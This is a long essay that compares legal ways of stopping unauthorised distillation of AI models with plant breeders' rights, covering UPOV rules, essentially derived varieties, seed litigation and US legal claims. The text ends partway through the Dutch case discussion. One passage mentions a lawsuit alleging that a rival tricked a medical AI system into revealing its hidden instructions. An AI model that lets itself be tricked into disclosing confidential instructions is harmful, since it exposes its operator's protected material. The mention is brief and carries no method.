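# Enforcing restrictions on model distillation: what plant variety protection can teach

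## Background: how models are distilled and how plant varieties are protected

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models, usually to get a cheaper model from an expensive one. A competitor can do it too, with little more than an account with the teacher's provider and some computers to train on. Unauthorised distillation, which is distillation that the provider has forbidden, is hard to police because the student is a separate model with nothing visibly copied into it.

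Plant breeders have long had a similar complaint. A new wheat or rose takes years to breed, but anyone who buys the seed or takes a cutting can multiply the plant or breed a slightly different one from it. Most countries now offer breeders a registered right in each variety, called a plant breeder's right, under rules set by the International Union for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants (UPOV). How much of this system could carry over to AI models depends on how similar the two kinds of copying are, and they are only partly similar.

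### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, though *KDFP* (2026), a paper on the method's foundations, traces the idea to work by Buciluă and colleagues in 2006. Averaging the predictions of many models gives better results than any one of them, but running many models for every user takes too much computation. The three Google researchers therefore trained a single small model to reproduce the combined models' output.

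"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" suggests that people may have been slow to explore distillation because they tend to identify a model's knowledge with its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But that knowledge can also be seen as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which another network can learn with different parameters. A ban on distillation is hard to enforce mostly because a model can copy another's knowledge without copying its parameters.

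An image classifier does not simply output a label. It gives a probability to every label it knows. Shown a photograph of a BMW, it may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". These ratios among the wrong answers hold a good deal of information about how the teacher generalises, and the bare label "BMW" holds none of it. Hinton and his co-authors used the full set of probabilities as "soft targets" for the student. Because the interesting probabilities are often too small to affect training, they first flattened the distribution with a temperature $T$:

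$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the teacher's raw score (logit) for label $i$, and $q_i$ is the resulting probability. The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value raises the small probabilities enough for the student to learn from them. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher, then runs at $T = 1$ after training.

On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network (the teacher) made 67 errors, and a smaller one (the student) trained in the ordinary way made 146. The student made only 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets, the probabilities the teacher assigned to each digit. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they adjusted a single number in the student to correct its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. They tuned this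 correction on the test set, which somewhat inflates the result. The student had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

### Learning from text alone

At each step, a language model also assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, then picks one. A laboratory that distils its own model can use all of these probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that most frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, do not expose their logits (the scores that determine the probabilities), so an outsider usually sees only the tokens the model picked. Researchers call this the black-box setting, and *KDFP* treats it as the only option when the teacher is proprietary.

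The procedure is short. The distiller assembles prompts, for instance mathematics problems or programming tasks, sends them to the teacher through its commercial interface, and stores the answers, generally discarding the bad ones. The next step is fine-tuning: the distiller takes an existing model and continues its training on the stored pairs. In the notation of *SODA* (2026), a paper on black-box methods, lightly simplified, the student minimises

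$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log q_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the teacher's answer, and $q_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that answer. Training raises the probability of the teacher's words. The teacher's parameters appear nowhere in the formula, and the same program would run unchanged on answers written by people.

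For problems that need several steps, the valuable part of a model's answer is often the reasoning trace, which is the working it writes before its conclusion. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) describes the usual format of a training example as the prompt, then the trace between two markers, then the final answer. Training on such examples gives a student model practice in producing the working as well as the answer.

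*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of that name, describes distillation in unusual detail. The team sampled several responses to each prompt from an intermediate version of R1, kept only the correct ones, and discarded any that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the team added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general tasks. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of roughly 4.3 billion. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six existing models on this data, making two or three passes for each. Four were from the Qwen family and two from the Llama family, and they ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

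The students outperformed the original instruction-tuned versions of those models. According to DeepSeek's reports, as summarised in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), they also beat small models that DeepSeek had trained directly by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that had produced R1. Other groups soon also distilled R1, which DeepSeek had released to the public. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys several of their datasets, which mostly pair mathematics and coding problems with checked R1 traces.

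A student trained only on a teacher's text misses "dark knowledge", the information in the probabilities of answers the teacher did not choose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists this as the main drawback of the black-box method. Results from the R1 students suggest that a distiller can still produce a useful model without it.

Distillation is attractive partly because of its low cost. DeepSeek put the computing cost of creating its dataset at about $10,000, and the cost of the rest of the training for R1 and its precursor at about $284,000, excluding the base model. Outsiders would pay the provider's prices rather than DeepSeek's internal ones, so the ratio would not apply directly to them.

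Distillation is also attractive to the teacher's owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a widely used and legitimate method that frontier laboratories routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models for customers. DeepSeek said it distilled R1 to widen access while using less energy. Anthropic objects to competitors using distillation to acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, and it accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this with its Claude models. The technique is the same whether or not the teacher's owner permits it, and the finished student model does not show whether permission was given.

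### How breeders make a new variety

A plant's genotype is its genetic makeup. Its phenotype is its observable traits, such as height, flowering time, fruit colour and disease resistance. The environment also shapes the phenotype, so the same seed may grow taller in one field than in another. UPOV's *International Convention for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants* (1991) defines a variety by the characteristics that result from a given genotype or combination of genotypes. The variety must differ from every other plant grouping in at least one of those characteristics, and it must be possible to propagate it unchanged.

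Breeders traditionally develop a new variety by crossing one parent line with another, growing the offspring, keeping the best and repeating this over several generations. A commercial maize breeder in the United States might screen about 1,000 plants to find 10 to 15 parents, cross those to get more than 150,000 offspring, and evaluate the offspring over six or seven years, discarding more than 99.9% of them (Yu and Chung, 2021, *Plant Variety Protection*). UPOV puts the development time at 10 to 15 years for many species.

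Breeders use backcrossing to add one missing trait, such as resistance to a fungus, to a good variety. They cross the variety with a donor plant that has the resistance, then cross the resistant offspring in each generation with the good variety. Each backcross halves the donor's average share of the genome, from one half after the first cross to $1/2^{\,n+1}$ after $n$ backcrosses. After six backcrosses that average is 1/128, or less than 1%, which agrees with Yu and Chung's figure of more than 99% for the good variety's share.

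Mutation can change even less. The breeder selects and propagates a plant in which some genes have changed, either by chance or because the breeder induced it. Genetic engineering and genome editing can make similarly small changes, and editing sometimes alters only a few letters of DNA. All of these methods start from a finished variety and keep nearly everything in it. Using them on somebody else's variety is the closest thing in plant breeding to distillation.

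A laboratory measures how much a plant has kept by reading molecular markers, which are positions in the DNA that vary between varieties. Common types include the SNP (single nucleotide polymorphism), a difference in one letter, and the SSR (simple sequence repeat), a short sequence that repeats a different number of times in different plants. For a third type, AFLP (amplified fragment length polymorphism), the laboratory cuts the DNA with enzymes and compares the lengths of the pieces. Weather does not affect the results, and the laboratory can use a seed as the sample.

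However, markers are a poor, or at least uneven, guide to what a plant looks like. Most of those in use have no direct link to a trait. Yu and Chung report a study of 169 barley varieties in which 25 SNPs perfectly predicted three of the 14 characteristics used in registration and predicted the others with 81% to 91% success.

### Registering a variety

UPOV is an intergovernmental organisation in Geneva, founded under a 1961 convention. The convention's current version dates from 1991 and took effect in 1998. UPOV (2026) counted 80 members covering 99 states, and about 33,850 applications for protection during 2025. Nearly 21,000 of those went to China, according to UPOV's *Plant Variety Protection Statistics for the period 2021-2025* (2026), and breeders worldwide held more than 209,000 rights at the end of 2025. UPOV's members grant these rights, not UPOV itself, so a breeder applies to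 each member separately, although a single application to the European Union covers all 27 of its states.

A variety must meet four conditions to be protected. It must be new, which means that any sales by the breeder began no more than one year before the application in the territory where it is filed, and no more than four years before it elsewhere (six for trees and vines). It must be distinct, meaning clearly distinguishable from every variety already commonly known. It must be uniform, so that its plants are sufficiently alike, and stable, so that they stay the same after repeated propagation. It also needs a name of its own.

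To check the last three conditions, examiners normally grow the candidate alongside similar varieties for two seasons at two sites and record its phenotype, meaning its observable characteristics. UPOV states that a DNA profile is not the basis for protection, although it may serve as supporting information. However, in *Genomic Tools for Variety Registration and Protection*, Lübberstedt and Merrick describe growing interest in using DNA markers for registration.

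Once the variety is registered, others need the holder's permission to multiply, sell, export or import it, or to stock it for those purposes. The right lasts at least 20 years, or 25 for trees and vines. It can cover the harvest as well as the seed if someone grew the crop from unauthorised seed and the holder had no reasonable opportunity to act earlier. Private non-commercial use and experiments need no permission. The breeder's exemption also lets anyone breed new varieties from a protected one. However, the holder keeps control of the result if it is an essentially derived variety, one that retains almost all of the original's genome and its essential characteristics.

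### The same problem, with a different kind of copy

Plant breeders and AI companies can earn money from their products only by giving customers access to them, which also helps competitors catch up. Any seed a breeder sells can be used for further breeding, and any answer a model gives can be used as a training example. In both industries the expensive part is the search, whether through 150,000 maize plants or through long runs of reinforcement learning, and a competitor who starts from the finished product skips most of it. The copy can also look different from the original. A breeder can backcross a different flower colour into someone else's rose, and a distiller can choose a student model of a different size, take only the skills it wants from the teacher, and give the result a new name and manner of speaking.

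The main difference is in what passes from the original to the copy. A bred plant inherits DNA, so even if its flowers look different, a laboratory can find evidence of its parentage in a seed. A student model distilled from text inherits no parameters from its teacher. DeepSeek's largest student, for example, is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned to learn its way of reasoning from R1, which has about 660 billion parameters. In breeding terms, Llama is roughly the genetic parent, and R1 is a separate variety whose traits the breeder selected for. Comparing the student's parameters with those of other models would point to Llama but provide no evidence about R1. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, therefore look for the teacher by comparing outputs. Similar outputs are weaker evidence than DNA, since two models can also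 answer alike because they learned from the same public text.

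## Deciding what is protected and what stays free

A plant breeder's right consists of a list of acts that need the breeder's permission and a shorter list of exceptions. No equivalent right exists for AI models. A provider that wants to stop a distiller has to rely on laws written for other purposes, and most of them work poorly for this, especially against someone who never opened an account.

### The acts that need permission

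UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* (2023) reprint the list in Article 14(1) of the 1991 convention of seven acts that require the breeder's permission: producing or multiplying the variety, conditioning it for propagation (cleaning seed for planting, for example), offering it for sale, selling or otherwise marketing it, exporting it, importing it, and stocking it for any of these purposes. All seven concern propagating material, meaning seed, cuttings or anything else from which a person can grow the variety again. The breeder may attach conditions to that permission, and each country may add acts to the list.

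For a model, the propagating material would be its parameters, since anyone who has them can make perfect copies. The provider of a closed model keeps the parameters on its servers and sells only answers, which are more like a harvest. A breeder controls a harvest only if it came from unauthorised seed, but every answer a distiller collects comes from the provider's own copy of the model. So a right that followed Article 14(1) word for word would cover someone who stole the parameters but not someone who distilled the model.

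The term of protection would also need to change. A breeder's right lasts two decades or more, but providers often replace a model within a year or two, so even a short right would still be in force after a model had lost most of its commercial value.

### The exceptions, and why breeders may use each other's work

UPOV's *Exceptions to the Breeder's Right* lists three compulsory exceptions under Article 15: acts done privately and for non-commercial purposes, acts done for experimental purposes, and breeding other varieties.

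UPOV's 1991 convention leaves a fourth exception, for farm-saved seed, to each country. A country may let farmers save seed from a crop they grew on their own land and replant it there, within reasonable limits and with safeguards for the breeder's interests. The European Union allows this for listed crops. Small farmers pay nothing and larger ones pay a reduced fee. American farmers may save protected seed for their own fields but may not sell it for planting. The closest equivalent for models would be a company training a small model on a teacher's answers and using it only in-house, for example to sort customer emails. A legislature could allow that, with or without a fee, and still forbid the company to sell the student model.

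The breeder's exemption matters most here. It lets breeders cross protected varieties and sell the resulting new variety, normally without owing the parents' owners anything. Breeders need this freedom because they develop new varieties from existing ones, as when a new wheat is bred from older wheats. If every cross needed the consent of every parent's owner, a breeder would have to negotiate with direct competitors before starting work, and any of them could refuse. Waiting for the rights to expire could add many years to work that is already slow.

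The exemption does not allow a breeder to sell an essentially derived variety or a variety whose production requires repeated use of the protected one. Hybrid maize is the usual example of the second kind, because the seed company has to cross the same two parent lines for every new batch.

A breeder's exemption for models would let anyone with lawful access train on a model's outputs and sell the result, unless the student model was similar enough to its teacher to fall under a rule for derivatives. Clauses forbidding customers to train competing models would lose most of their effect. A provider could still choose its customers, since the exemption does not oblige a breeder to supply seed to a rival. The limit on repeated use would carry over fairly easily. A product that forwards each question to the teacher would need permission, but a student that runs without the teacher once trained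 would not.

Whether providers could accept a similar exemption for distillation depends on how much the derivation rule covers. Most crosses between two varieties are far from copies of either, so plant breeders give up relatively little by allowing them. Providers would give up much more by allowing distillation, because a distiller can copy a model's most expensive skill and leave the rest.

### How American seed companies narrowed the exemption

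The US Plant Variety Protection Act has a breeder's exemption, but American seed companies found ways around it. The most important was the utility patent, the ordinary kind that covers machines and drugs. In J.E.M. Ag Supply v. Pioneer Hi-Bred (2001), the Supreme Court held that utility patents can cover plants, including those that also qualify for a breeder's certificate. US patent law has no exemption for breeding, so a company that holds both rights in a maize line can forbid competitors to cross it.

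Companies also put licence terms on the seed bag. Pioneer's label in that case let the buyer grow grain or forage but not use the crop for seed. A label binds only the buyer, though, and seed can pass to people who never agreed to the terms. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought mixed soybeans from a grain elevator. He planted them, sprayed weedkiller, and saved seed from the surviving plants, which carried Monsanto's patented resistance to it. In Bowman v. Monsanto (2013) the Supreme Court unanimously found that he had infringed the patent by growing new copies of the patented seed, even though the beans he bought came with no licence.

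The third tool was secrecy. A company that sells hybrid maize can keep the inbred parent lines to itself. In Pioneer Hi-Bred v. Holden Foundation Seeds (1994), Pioneer argued that Holden, which supplied parent lines to other seed companies, had bred several of its lines from a secret Pioneer parent. Holden answered that they came from its own stock. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit accepted that the genetic makeup of a parent line can be a trade secret, agreed that Holden had misappropriated it, and upheld damages of about $46.7 million. Pioneer's claim depended on its having kept the parents off the market, but did not require a contract with Holden.

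Corteva, which now owns Pioneer, used several of these tools together against Inari, a gene-editing start-up. American patent applicants may deposit seed with a depository, because a written description is often not enough for a reader to make a living thing. Inari obtained Corteva's seed more than 200 times from one depository, the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), under agreements that prohibited commercial use and transfer. Corteva sued in Delaware in September 2023. According to the legal news service MLex (2026), Corteva alleged that Inari shipped the seed abroad and sequenced, propagated and edited it there to develop competing products.

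Inari's main defence was that patent rules require deposits to be open to the public, so nobody could restrict their use. According to The Capitol Forum's *The Checkbox That Could Break the Patent Bargain*, the argument came down to a box that buyers ticked about their intended use, which Inari considered legally irrelevant. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026) partly supported Inari. The department argued that patents give inventors exclusivity in return for disclosing their inventions, so "reading" a deposit to understand it cannot be infringement. It took no position on anything Inari did beyond reading.

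On 21 August 2026, in *Corteva Agriscience LLC v. Inari Agriculture, Inc*, Judge Murphy (2026) agreed that reading is privileged but held that any other act is "fair game" under ordinary patent and contract law. The deposit rule requires public availability and contains nothing about commercial use or transfer, so ATCC's restrictions did not conflict with it. He left it to a jury to decide whether Inari had broken those restrictions.

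The jury never reached a verdict, because Corteva and Inari settled. Law360's *Seed Patent Fight Settles 3 Days Into Trial* reported the settlement. The full terms are confidential, but *Seed Innovation Case Ends with Settlement* (Martin, 2026) reports that Inari agreed to destroy the Corteva material it had obtained from depositories, along with anything it had developed from it, and to transfer its intellectual property in edited versions of Corteva's genetically modified traits. The two companies also plan to negotiate some licences. No court has therefore drawn the line between reading a seed and exploiting it.

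A model's interface resembles the depository in that almost anyone can get access by accepting standard terms. A provider is in a stronger position than Corteva in one way, because it has made no patent bargain over its model's answers and owes the public no access to them. Corteva was not a party to ATCC's agreements, but Murphy let it proceed as an intended beneficiary because the agreements expressly set out depositors' rights. A provider that sells through a cloud company could try to get the same standing from the cloud company's contracts. That would let the provider sue as well as the cloud company, but it would not bind a distiller who had agreed to nothing.

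### What a provider could plead against a distiller

Accusations of unauthorised distillation are much easier to find than court rulings. When Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories in February 2026, it had announced no suit against them, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*. In May, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) found no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property. In September, OpenAI also alleged wide-scale distillation by Moonshot, one of the three laboratories, according to Ruberry (2026) in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

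A 2025 lawsuit over a related problem gives some idea of what a distillation complaint might contain. OpenEvidence, which makes a medical AI system, accused its rival Pathway Medical of tricking the system into revealing its hidden instructions, and brought trade-secret, computer-access and contract claims. The available analysis of distillation itself is hypothetical. *License to Distill*, from the venture investor Variant, sorts the claims Anthropic could bring into copyright, contract, and a mixed group of torts and statutes.

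Anthropic based its accusation on its terms of service and its regional restrictions. To win a claim under its terms, a provider has to show that the defendant accepted them, did what they forbid, and caused a loss. The first two are fairly easy to show when a laboratory opened the accounts itself and left records, but the loss is harder to quantify.

American courts may also refuse to enforce a contract that acts as a substitute for copyright. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, which had copied public posts from the platform, partly because X was trying to control material in which it held no copyright. A provider would reply that its answers, unlike public posts, are private and paid for, and that seems to me the stronger argument.

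The larger weakness is that a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Variant describes a user who sells logs of their own conversations through a browser plug-in, and a router that gives customers access to a model while collecting their traces. The buyer of either collection may never have seen the provider's terms. Researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere took this route early, training the chatbot Vicuna on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. According to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, direct extraction may be simple enough to stop, but the purchase of third parties' conversations remains hard to stop. A provider can sue an outsider for interfering with a contract, but it must show that the outsider knew of the contract and deliberately brought about the breach. A laboratory that hires a proxy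 service could be liable on that basis, but one that downloads a public dataset probably would not be.

**Copyright** binds everyone, including people who signed no contract, but the provider must own a copyright in the answers and show that the distiller copied protected expression. US copyright requires a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. confirmed in Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), and usually no one at the provider is the author of a model's answer to a user's prompt. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) raises the same problem for Claude's outputs. OpenAI's position is weaker still, because its terms of use from December 2024 assign any rights it has in the output to the user.

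Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence (2025) shows how copyright could restrict distillation if model outputs had human authors. Ross trained a legal search tool on memos that a contractor had written using Westlaw's headnotes, which are lawyers' short summaries of points of law. A federal judge in Delaware rejected Ross's fair-use defence, largely because Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw, and Ross appealed. The judge applied copyright even though Ross had obtained the material through an intermediary, as a distiller might.

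**Trade secret** law requires a provider to identify information that is valuable because it is secret, show that it took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and show that the defendant obtained or used it improperly. A model's parameters would easily qualify. Answers that the provider sends to millions of customers have a much weaker claim, and American law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they acquired lawfully. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes whether systematically extracted outputs qualify at all as a novel question.

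The best precedent for providers may be Compulife v. Newman (2020), about a database of insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a quote on a public website, but the defendants used a bot to collect millions. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court held that taking so many could be improper even though each quote was public. A provider could argue that a million reasoning traces reveal the method, even if one reveals little. If a court accepted this, the provider would also have a claim against a buyer who knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the traces improperly. Holden is less helpful because Pioneer's secret was the parent line itself, and a distiller never gets the parameters.

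**Computer-access law.** Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a provider must show that the defendant entered a computer without authorisation, or went into parts of it that were off limits, and that this caused at least $5,000 of loss. Using permitted access for a forbidden purpose is not enough. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the act when he searched a database in return for a bribe, because his job entitled him to use that database. An ordinary paying customer who trains a model on the provider's answers seems to be in a similar position, because the customer was allowed to use the service.

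Someone who returns under a false name after the provider has banned them lacks authorization under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit found a violation where a company kept entering Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop. Just Security therefore considers the act a more direct fit than trade-secret law for campaigns that used fraudulent credentials, though it expects indictments of people in China to be hard to enforce. A claim under the act requires unauthorized access but no contract, so a laboratory that only bought stored conversations would probably escape liability unless it had helped to arrange that access.

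**Patents.** Patents served seed companies well because they bind people who have no contract with the owner and require no proof of copying. The owner does have to show that the defendant practised every element of a patented claim. Monsanto could do that because the patented gene reappears in each generation of seed. A teacher's patented architecture or training method need not reappear in the student, which may have a different design and learn by ordinary fine-tuning. A patent on the skill itself would probably fail, since US law excludes abstract ideas. In Recentive Analytics v. Fox (2025), the Federal Circuit rejected patents that merely applied generic machine learning to a new kind of data. A provider would also have to publish how its invention works, which most are very reluctant to do.

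A distiller that runs its own fake accounts thus faces at least two reasonable claims, while one that buys conversations second-hand faces mostly untested ones. A breeder with a certificate is in a much stronger position than a model developer, because the right applies to anyone who multiplies the variety, however they got the seed, and American courts presume the certificate valid. Inari challenged the validity of Corteva's certificates by attacking the method Corteva had used to show that its varieties were distinct. Murphy rejected that part of the defence because Inari had not produced evidence that any particular variety failed the test.

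### The objection that providers did the same

Critics accuse AI companies of a double standard because they trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking, and now object when others train on their models' outputs. The usual example is Anthropic, which authors sued for downloading about 7 million pirated books. In June 2025 a federal judge held that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use but let the claims over the pirated copies proceed. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. A distiller can ask why training on answers it paid for is theft if training on purchased books can be fair.

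Fudan University adds that Western researchers distilled OpenAI's models early and openly, citing Vicuna and Stanford's Alpaca, and that American companies build on Chinese models too. Its example of the latter is Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor, which developers discovered was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This example is weak because Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 as open source, so Cursor did not need to evade any access controls, though it may deserve criticism for not disclosing the source at first.

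Just Security replies that the conduct differs. The Chinese laboratories allegedly used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get past restrictions, and American authors can sue American AI companies in American courts. It also argues that the government's national-security interest does not depend on whether the companies behaved well. The point about fraud is a good reason to act against fraud, but it does not explain why a customer who signs up honestly, pays the bill and trains a model on the answers has done something worse than a company that scraped the web. Just Security concedes that some of that scraping may have violated websites' terms of service.

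Seed companies have had a similar argument. Inari's *Setting the Record Straight on the Corteva Litigation* (2026) alleges that Corteva itself bought and analysed thousands of competitors' deposits from ATCC over the past decade. Buying and analysing may be only the reading that Murphy called privileged, so the allegation does not show that Corteva did what it accused Inari of doing. The breeder's exemption addresses the complaint more directly by giving every breeder the same freedom to use the others' varieties. A model provider relying on such a rule would have to accept that competitors may learn from its answers, much as it learned from other people's text, and object only to student models that too closely resemble its own.

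## Deciding when a plant variety is essentially derived

Until 1991, the breeder's exemption had almost no limit and covered any new variety that was distinct from the original. Distinctness requires only one clear difference, which need not matter to anyone who grows or eats the plant.

In *Nador Cott Protection SAS v Asda Stores Limited & Anor* (2026), a Patents Court case about mandarins, the judge repeats an example of the problem given by lawyers for Asda, the British supermarket chain. A breeder spends years and a lot of money developing a crisp and juicy apple. A second breeder takes that apple and introduces a mutation that puts a tiny spot at the base of each leaf. The spot is uniform and stable, so the spotted apple qualifies for its own right. The second breeder can then sell it in competition with the original without having paid for any of the work that made the apple crisp and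 juicy.

Breeders were also at a disadvantage against patent holders. A company could insert a patented gene into someone else's protected variety, and the patent would then cover the modified plant. The breeder of the original variety needed the company's permission to sell the modified plant, but could not stop the company from selling it.

The delegates who revised the convention in Geneva in March 1991 responded with Article 14(5). The second breeder may still create and register the spotted apple, but now needs the first breeder's permission to sell it. The office that grants plant breeders' rights does not consider derivation, so the first breeder has to raise it. The delegates knew their definition was imprecise and asked UPOV to start drafting guidelines immediately after the conference.

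### What the definition requires

Under Article 14(5)(b), an essentially derived variety (EDV) must meet three conditions:

1. **Derivation.** It comes predominantly from the initial variety, directly or through another variety that does, "while retaining the expression of the essential characteristics" that the initial variety's genotype produces.
2. **Distinctness.** It is clearly distinguishable from the initial variety.
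3. **Conformity.** It matches the initial variety in those essential characteristics, "except for the differences which result from the act of derivation".

The convention gives examples of how a breeder might produce such a variety: selecting a mutant, selecting an unusual plant from a field of the initial variety, backcrossing, and genetic engineering. UPOV points out in its 2023 notes that these were the methods known in 1991 and that newer methods can count too.

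**Predominant derivation** concerns where the genome came from. According to UPOV, a variety should qualify only if it keeps almost the whole genome of the initial variety, more than ordinary crossing and selection would leave. A plant cannot take almost all of its genome from each of two different parents, so an EDV can have only one initial variety.

UPOV treats all plants with a single parent, such as mutants and gene-edited plants, as predominantly derived, without any measurement. A plant with two or more parents can also qualify if its breeder has repeatedly backcrossed it to one of them. But that parent's genetic share rises gradually with each backcross, and there is no biological cutoff for "predominant". UPOV suggests that each crop might have its own threshold of genetic similarity.

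But high similarity does not prove derivation. Two offspring of the same cross can be very alike even though neither descends from the other. Breeders who work separately can also end up with similar plants if they start from the same stock and select for the same traits, such as height, ripening time and suitability for machine harvesting. UPOV calls this convergent breeding. The rights holder may be able to use similarity to make the other breeder hand over breeding records, but those records can still show that the new variety came from a different source.

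**Distinctness** means the same here as in registration, and the difference can be as trivial as the spot on the apple leaf. The holder still controls a variety that fails this condition, because another part of Article 14(5) covers any variety not clearly distinguishable from the protected one.

**Essential characteristics** are the hardest part of the definition. UPOV says they are fundamental to the variety as a whole, and should contribute to its main features, performance or value and matter to someone in the chain from the seed supplier to the final user. They don't have to be characteristics that examiners record for registration, and they may change over time. Asda's lawyers suggested that petal colour is probably essential to an ornamental rose but not to a carrot, and that sweetness is probably essential to a plum but not to holly.

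The derivation and conformity conditions seem to conflict. Suppose petal colour is essential to a red rose, and a breeder irradiates the rose and gets a white one. The white rose has not retained the red petals, so it seems to fail the derivation condition. But the change resulted from the act of derivation, so the conformity condition allows it. The convention has no rule for which condition prevails.

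### Who has rights in a chain of derived varieties

Breeders can also derive new varieties from varieties that are themselves derived. Suppose Breeder 1 registers variety A, Breeder 2 selects a mutant of A and registers it as B, and Breeder 3 selects a mutant of B and registers it as C. Both B and C keep A's essential characteristics.

B and C are then both essentially derived from A. Breeder 1 has rights in both, although Breeder 3 may never have handled A. Breeder 2 has no rights in C, even though C came directly from B, because Article 14(5)(a) extends a breeder's right to derived varieties only if the protected variety is not itself an EDV. Selling B requires permission from Breeders 1 and 2, and selling C requires permission from Breeders 1 and 3. If Breeder 3 had not registered C, Breeder 1's permission would be enough to sell C.

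Once the right in A expires, selling C requires only Breeder 3's permission. The same is true if Breeder 1 never registered A. Breeder 2 gains nothing in either case, because B remains an EDV of A whether or not A is protected. These rules apply country by country, so Breeder 1 controls B and C only where a right in A is in force.

Under this rule, a seller needs consent from at most two breeders, the one at the start of the chain and the one whose variety is on sale, however long the chain grows. It also prevents someone who made one small change from charging everyone who makes another.

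However, each variety in the chain must meet the definition in relation to A, not just to the variety before it. A series of small steps could eventually produce a plant that has lost A's essential characteristics. That plant would seem to be free of everyone's rights, because it no longer meets the definition in relation to A, and the intermediate varieties are EDVs, which cannot be initial varieties. It could then become an initial variety itself.

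### From "one or very few" differences to no limit

UPOV's guidance on how much an EDV may differ from its initial variety has changed considerably. In its 2017 notes, UPOV inferred from the convention's examples that the differences that result from derivation "should be one or very few". It also treated the requirement to retain essential characteristics as a limit on those differences, and accepted that a mutation might change a plant so much that it was no longer an EDV. Under that guidance, the white rose would probably be free of the original breeder's rights.

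The 2017 notes left important questions open. *EDV rules*, an article from AIPH, a trade body for ornamental growers, raises the question of whether the rule should also cover varieties with more than a very few differences. This question became more pressing as genome editing spread, because the technique can change several characteristics at once and leave the rest of the genome almost untouched.

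A working group then rewrote the notes. UPOV's draft of September 2021 proposed ignoring every difference between a single-parent variety and its source, on the reasoning that all of them must have come from the act of derivation. Every mutant and gene-edited plant would then have counted as essentially derived, however valuable the change. The draft also allowed the differences to include essential characteristics. Mexico gave the example of maize in which a breeder changes only the colour of the grain.

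Spain objected that the conformity condition does not mention differences in essential characteristics, and that allowing them contradicted the requirement to retain those characteristics. It wanted a case-by-case assessment, and warned that the draft would favour traditional crossing and penalise breeders who used genomic techniques. Crossing two varieties and selecting among the offspring usually produces a variety well outside the rule, whereas a variety made by a precise and useful edit would always fall within it.

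UPOV's Council adopted the new notes on 27 October 2023, replacing those of 2017 (Better Seed, *UPOV Council Adopts New Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties*, 2023). It left out the sentence about ignoring every difference in single-parent varieties but kept the statement that such varieties automatically count as predominantly derived. That statement establishes where their genome came from, but not whether they have kept the essential characteristics.

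Paragraph 19 of UPOV's new notes replaced "one or very few" with an explanation that the conformity condition sets no upper limit on the number of differences and does not rule out differences in essential characteristics. Breeders saw this as a victory. HortiDaily's *Breeders welcome the adoption of the new explanatory notes* takes it to mean that a predominantly derived variety stays within the rule even if it differs in one or more essential characteristics. The breeders also asked UPOV's members to change their national laws to match.

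That goes further than paragraph 19, which concerns only the conformity condition. Elsewhere in the same notes, UPOV repeats that a derived variety must retain the expression of the essential characteristics. The notes are also not binding. UPOV states at the start that only the convention itself creates obligations for its members, so a court may read the text differently.

### Two Dutch cases about the same flower

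Courts worldwide have applied the rule only a handful of times. *Essentially Derived Varieties* (Overdijk, 2013), a Dutch lawyer's presentation at a UPOV seminar, covers three published cases from the Netherlands.

The 2008 freesia case was the easiest. A DNA test found no difference between the protected variety, Ricastor, and a later one called Mercurius. The two were identical in 38 of 39 listed characteristics, and the exception was a slightly rougher stem. The flowers also differed in size, but size was not on the list. The judge found infringement and ordered the seller to stop marketing Mercurius.

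The other two cases concerned Dangypmini, a gypsophila that the breeder Danziger sells as Million Stars. Gypsophila has many tiny white flowers, and florists use it to fill out bouquets. Danziger won an early ruling against one competitor and lost on appeal against another, largely because the courts weighed DNA and appearance differently.

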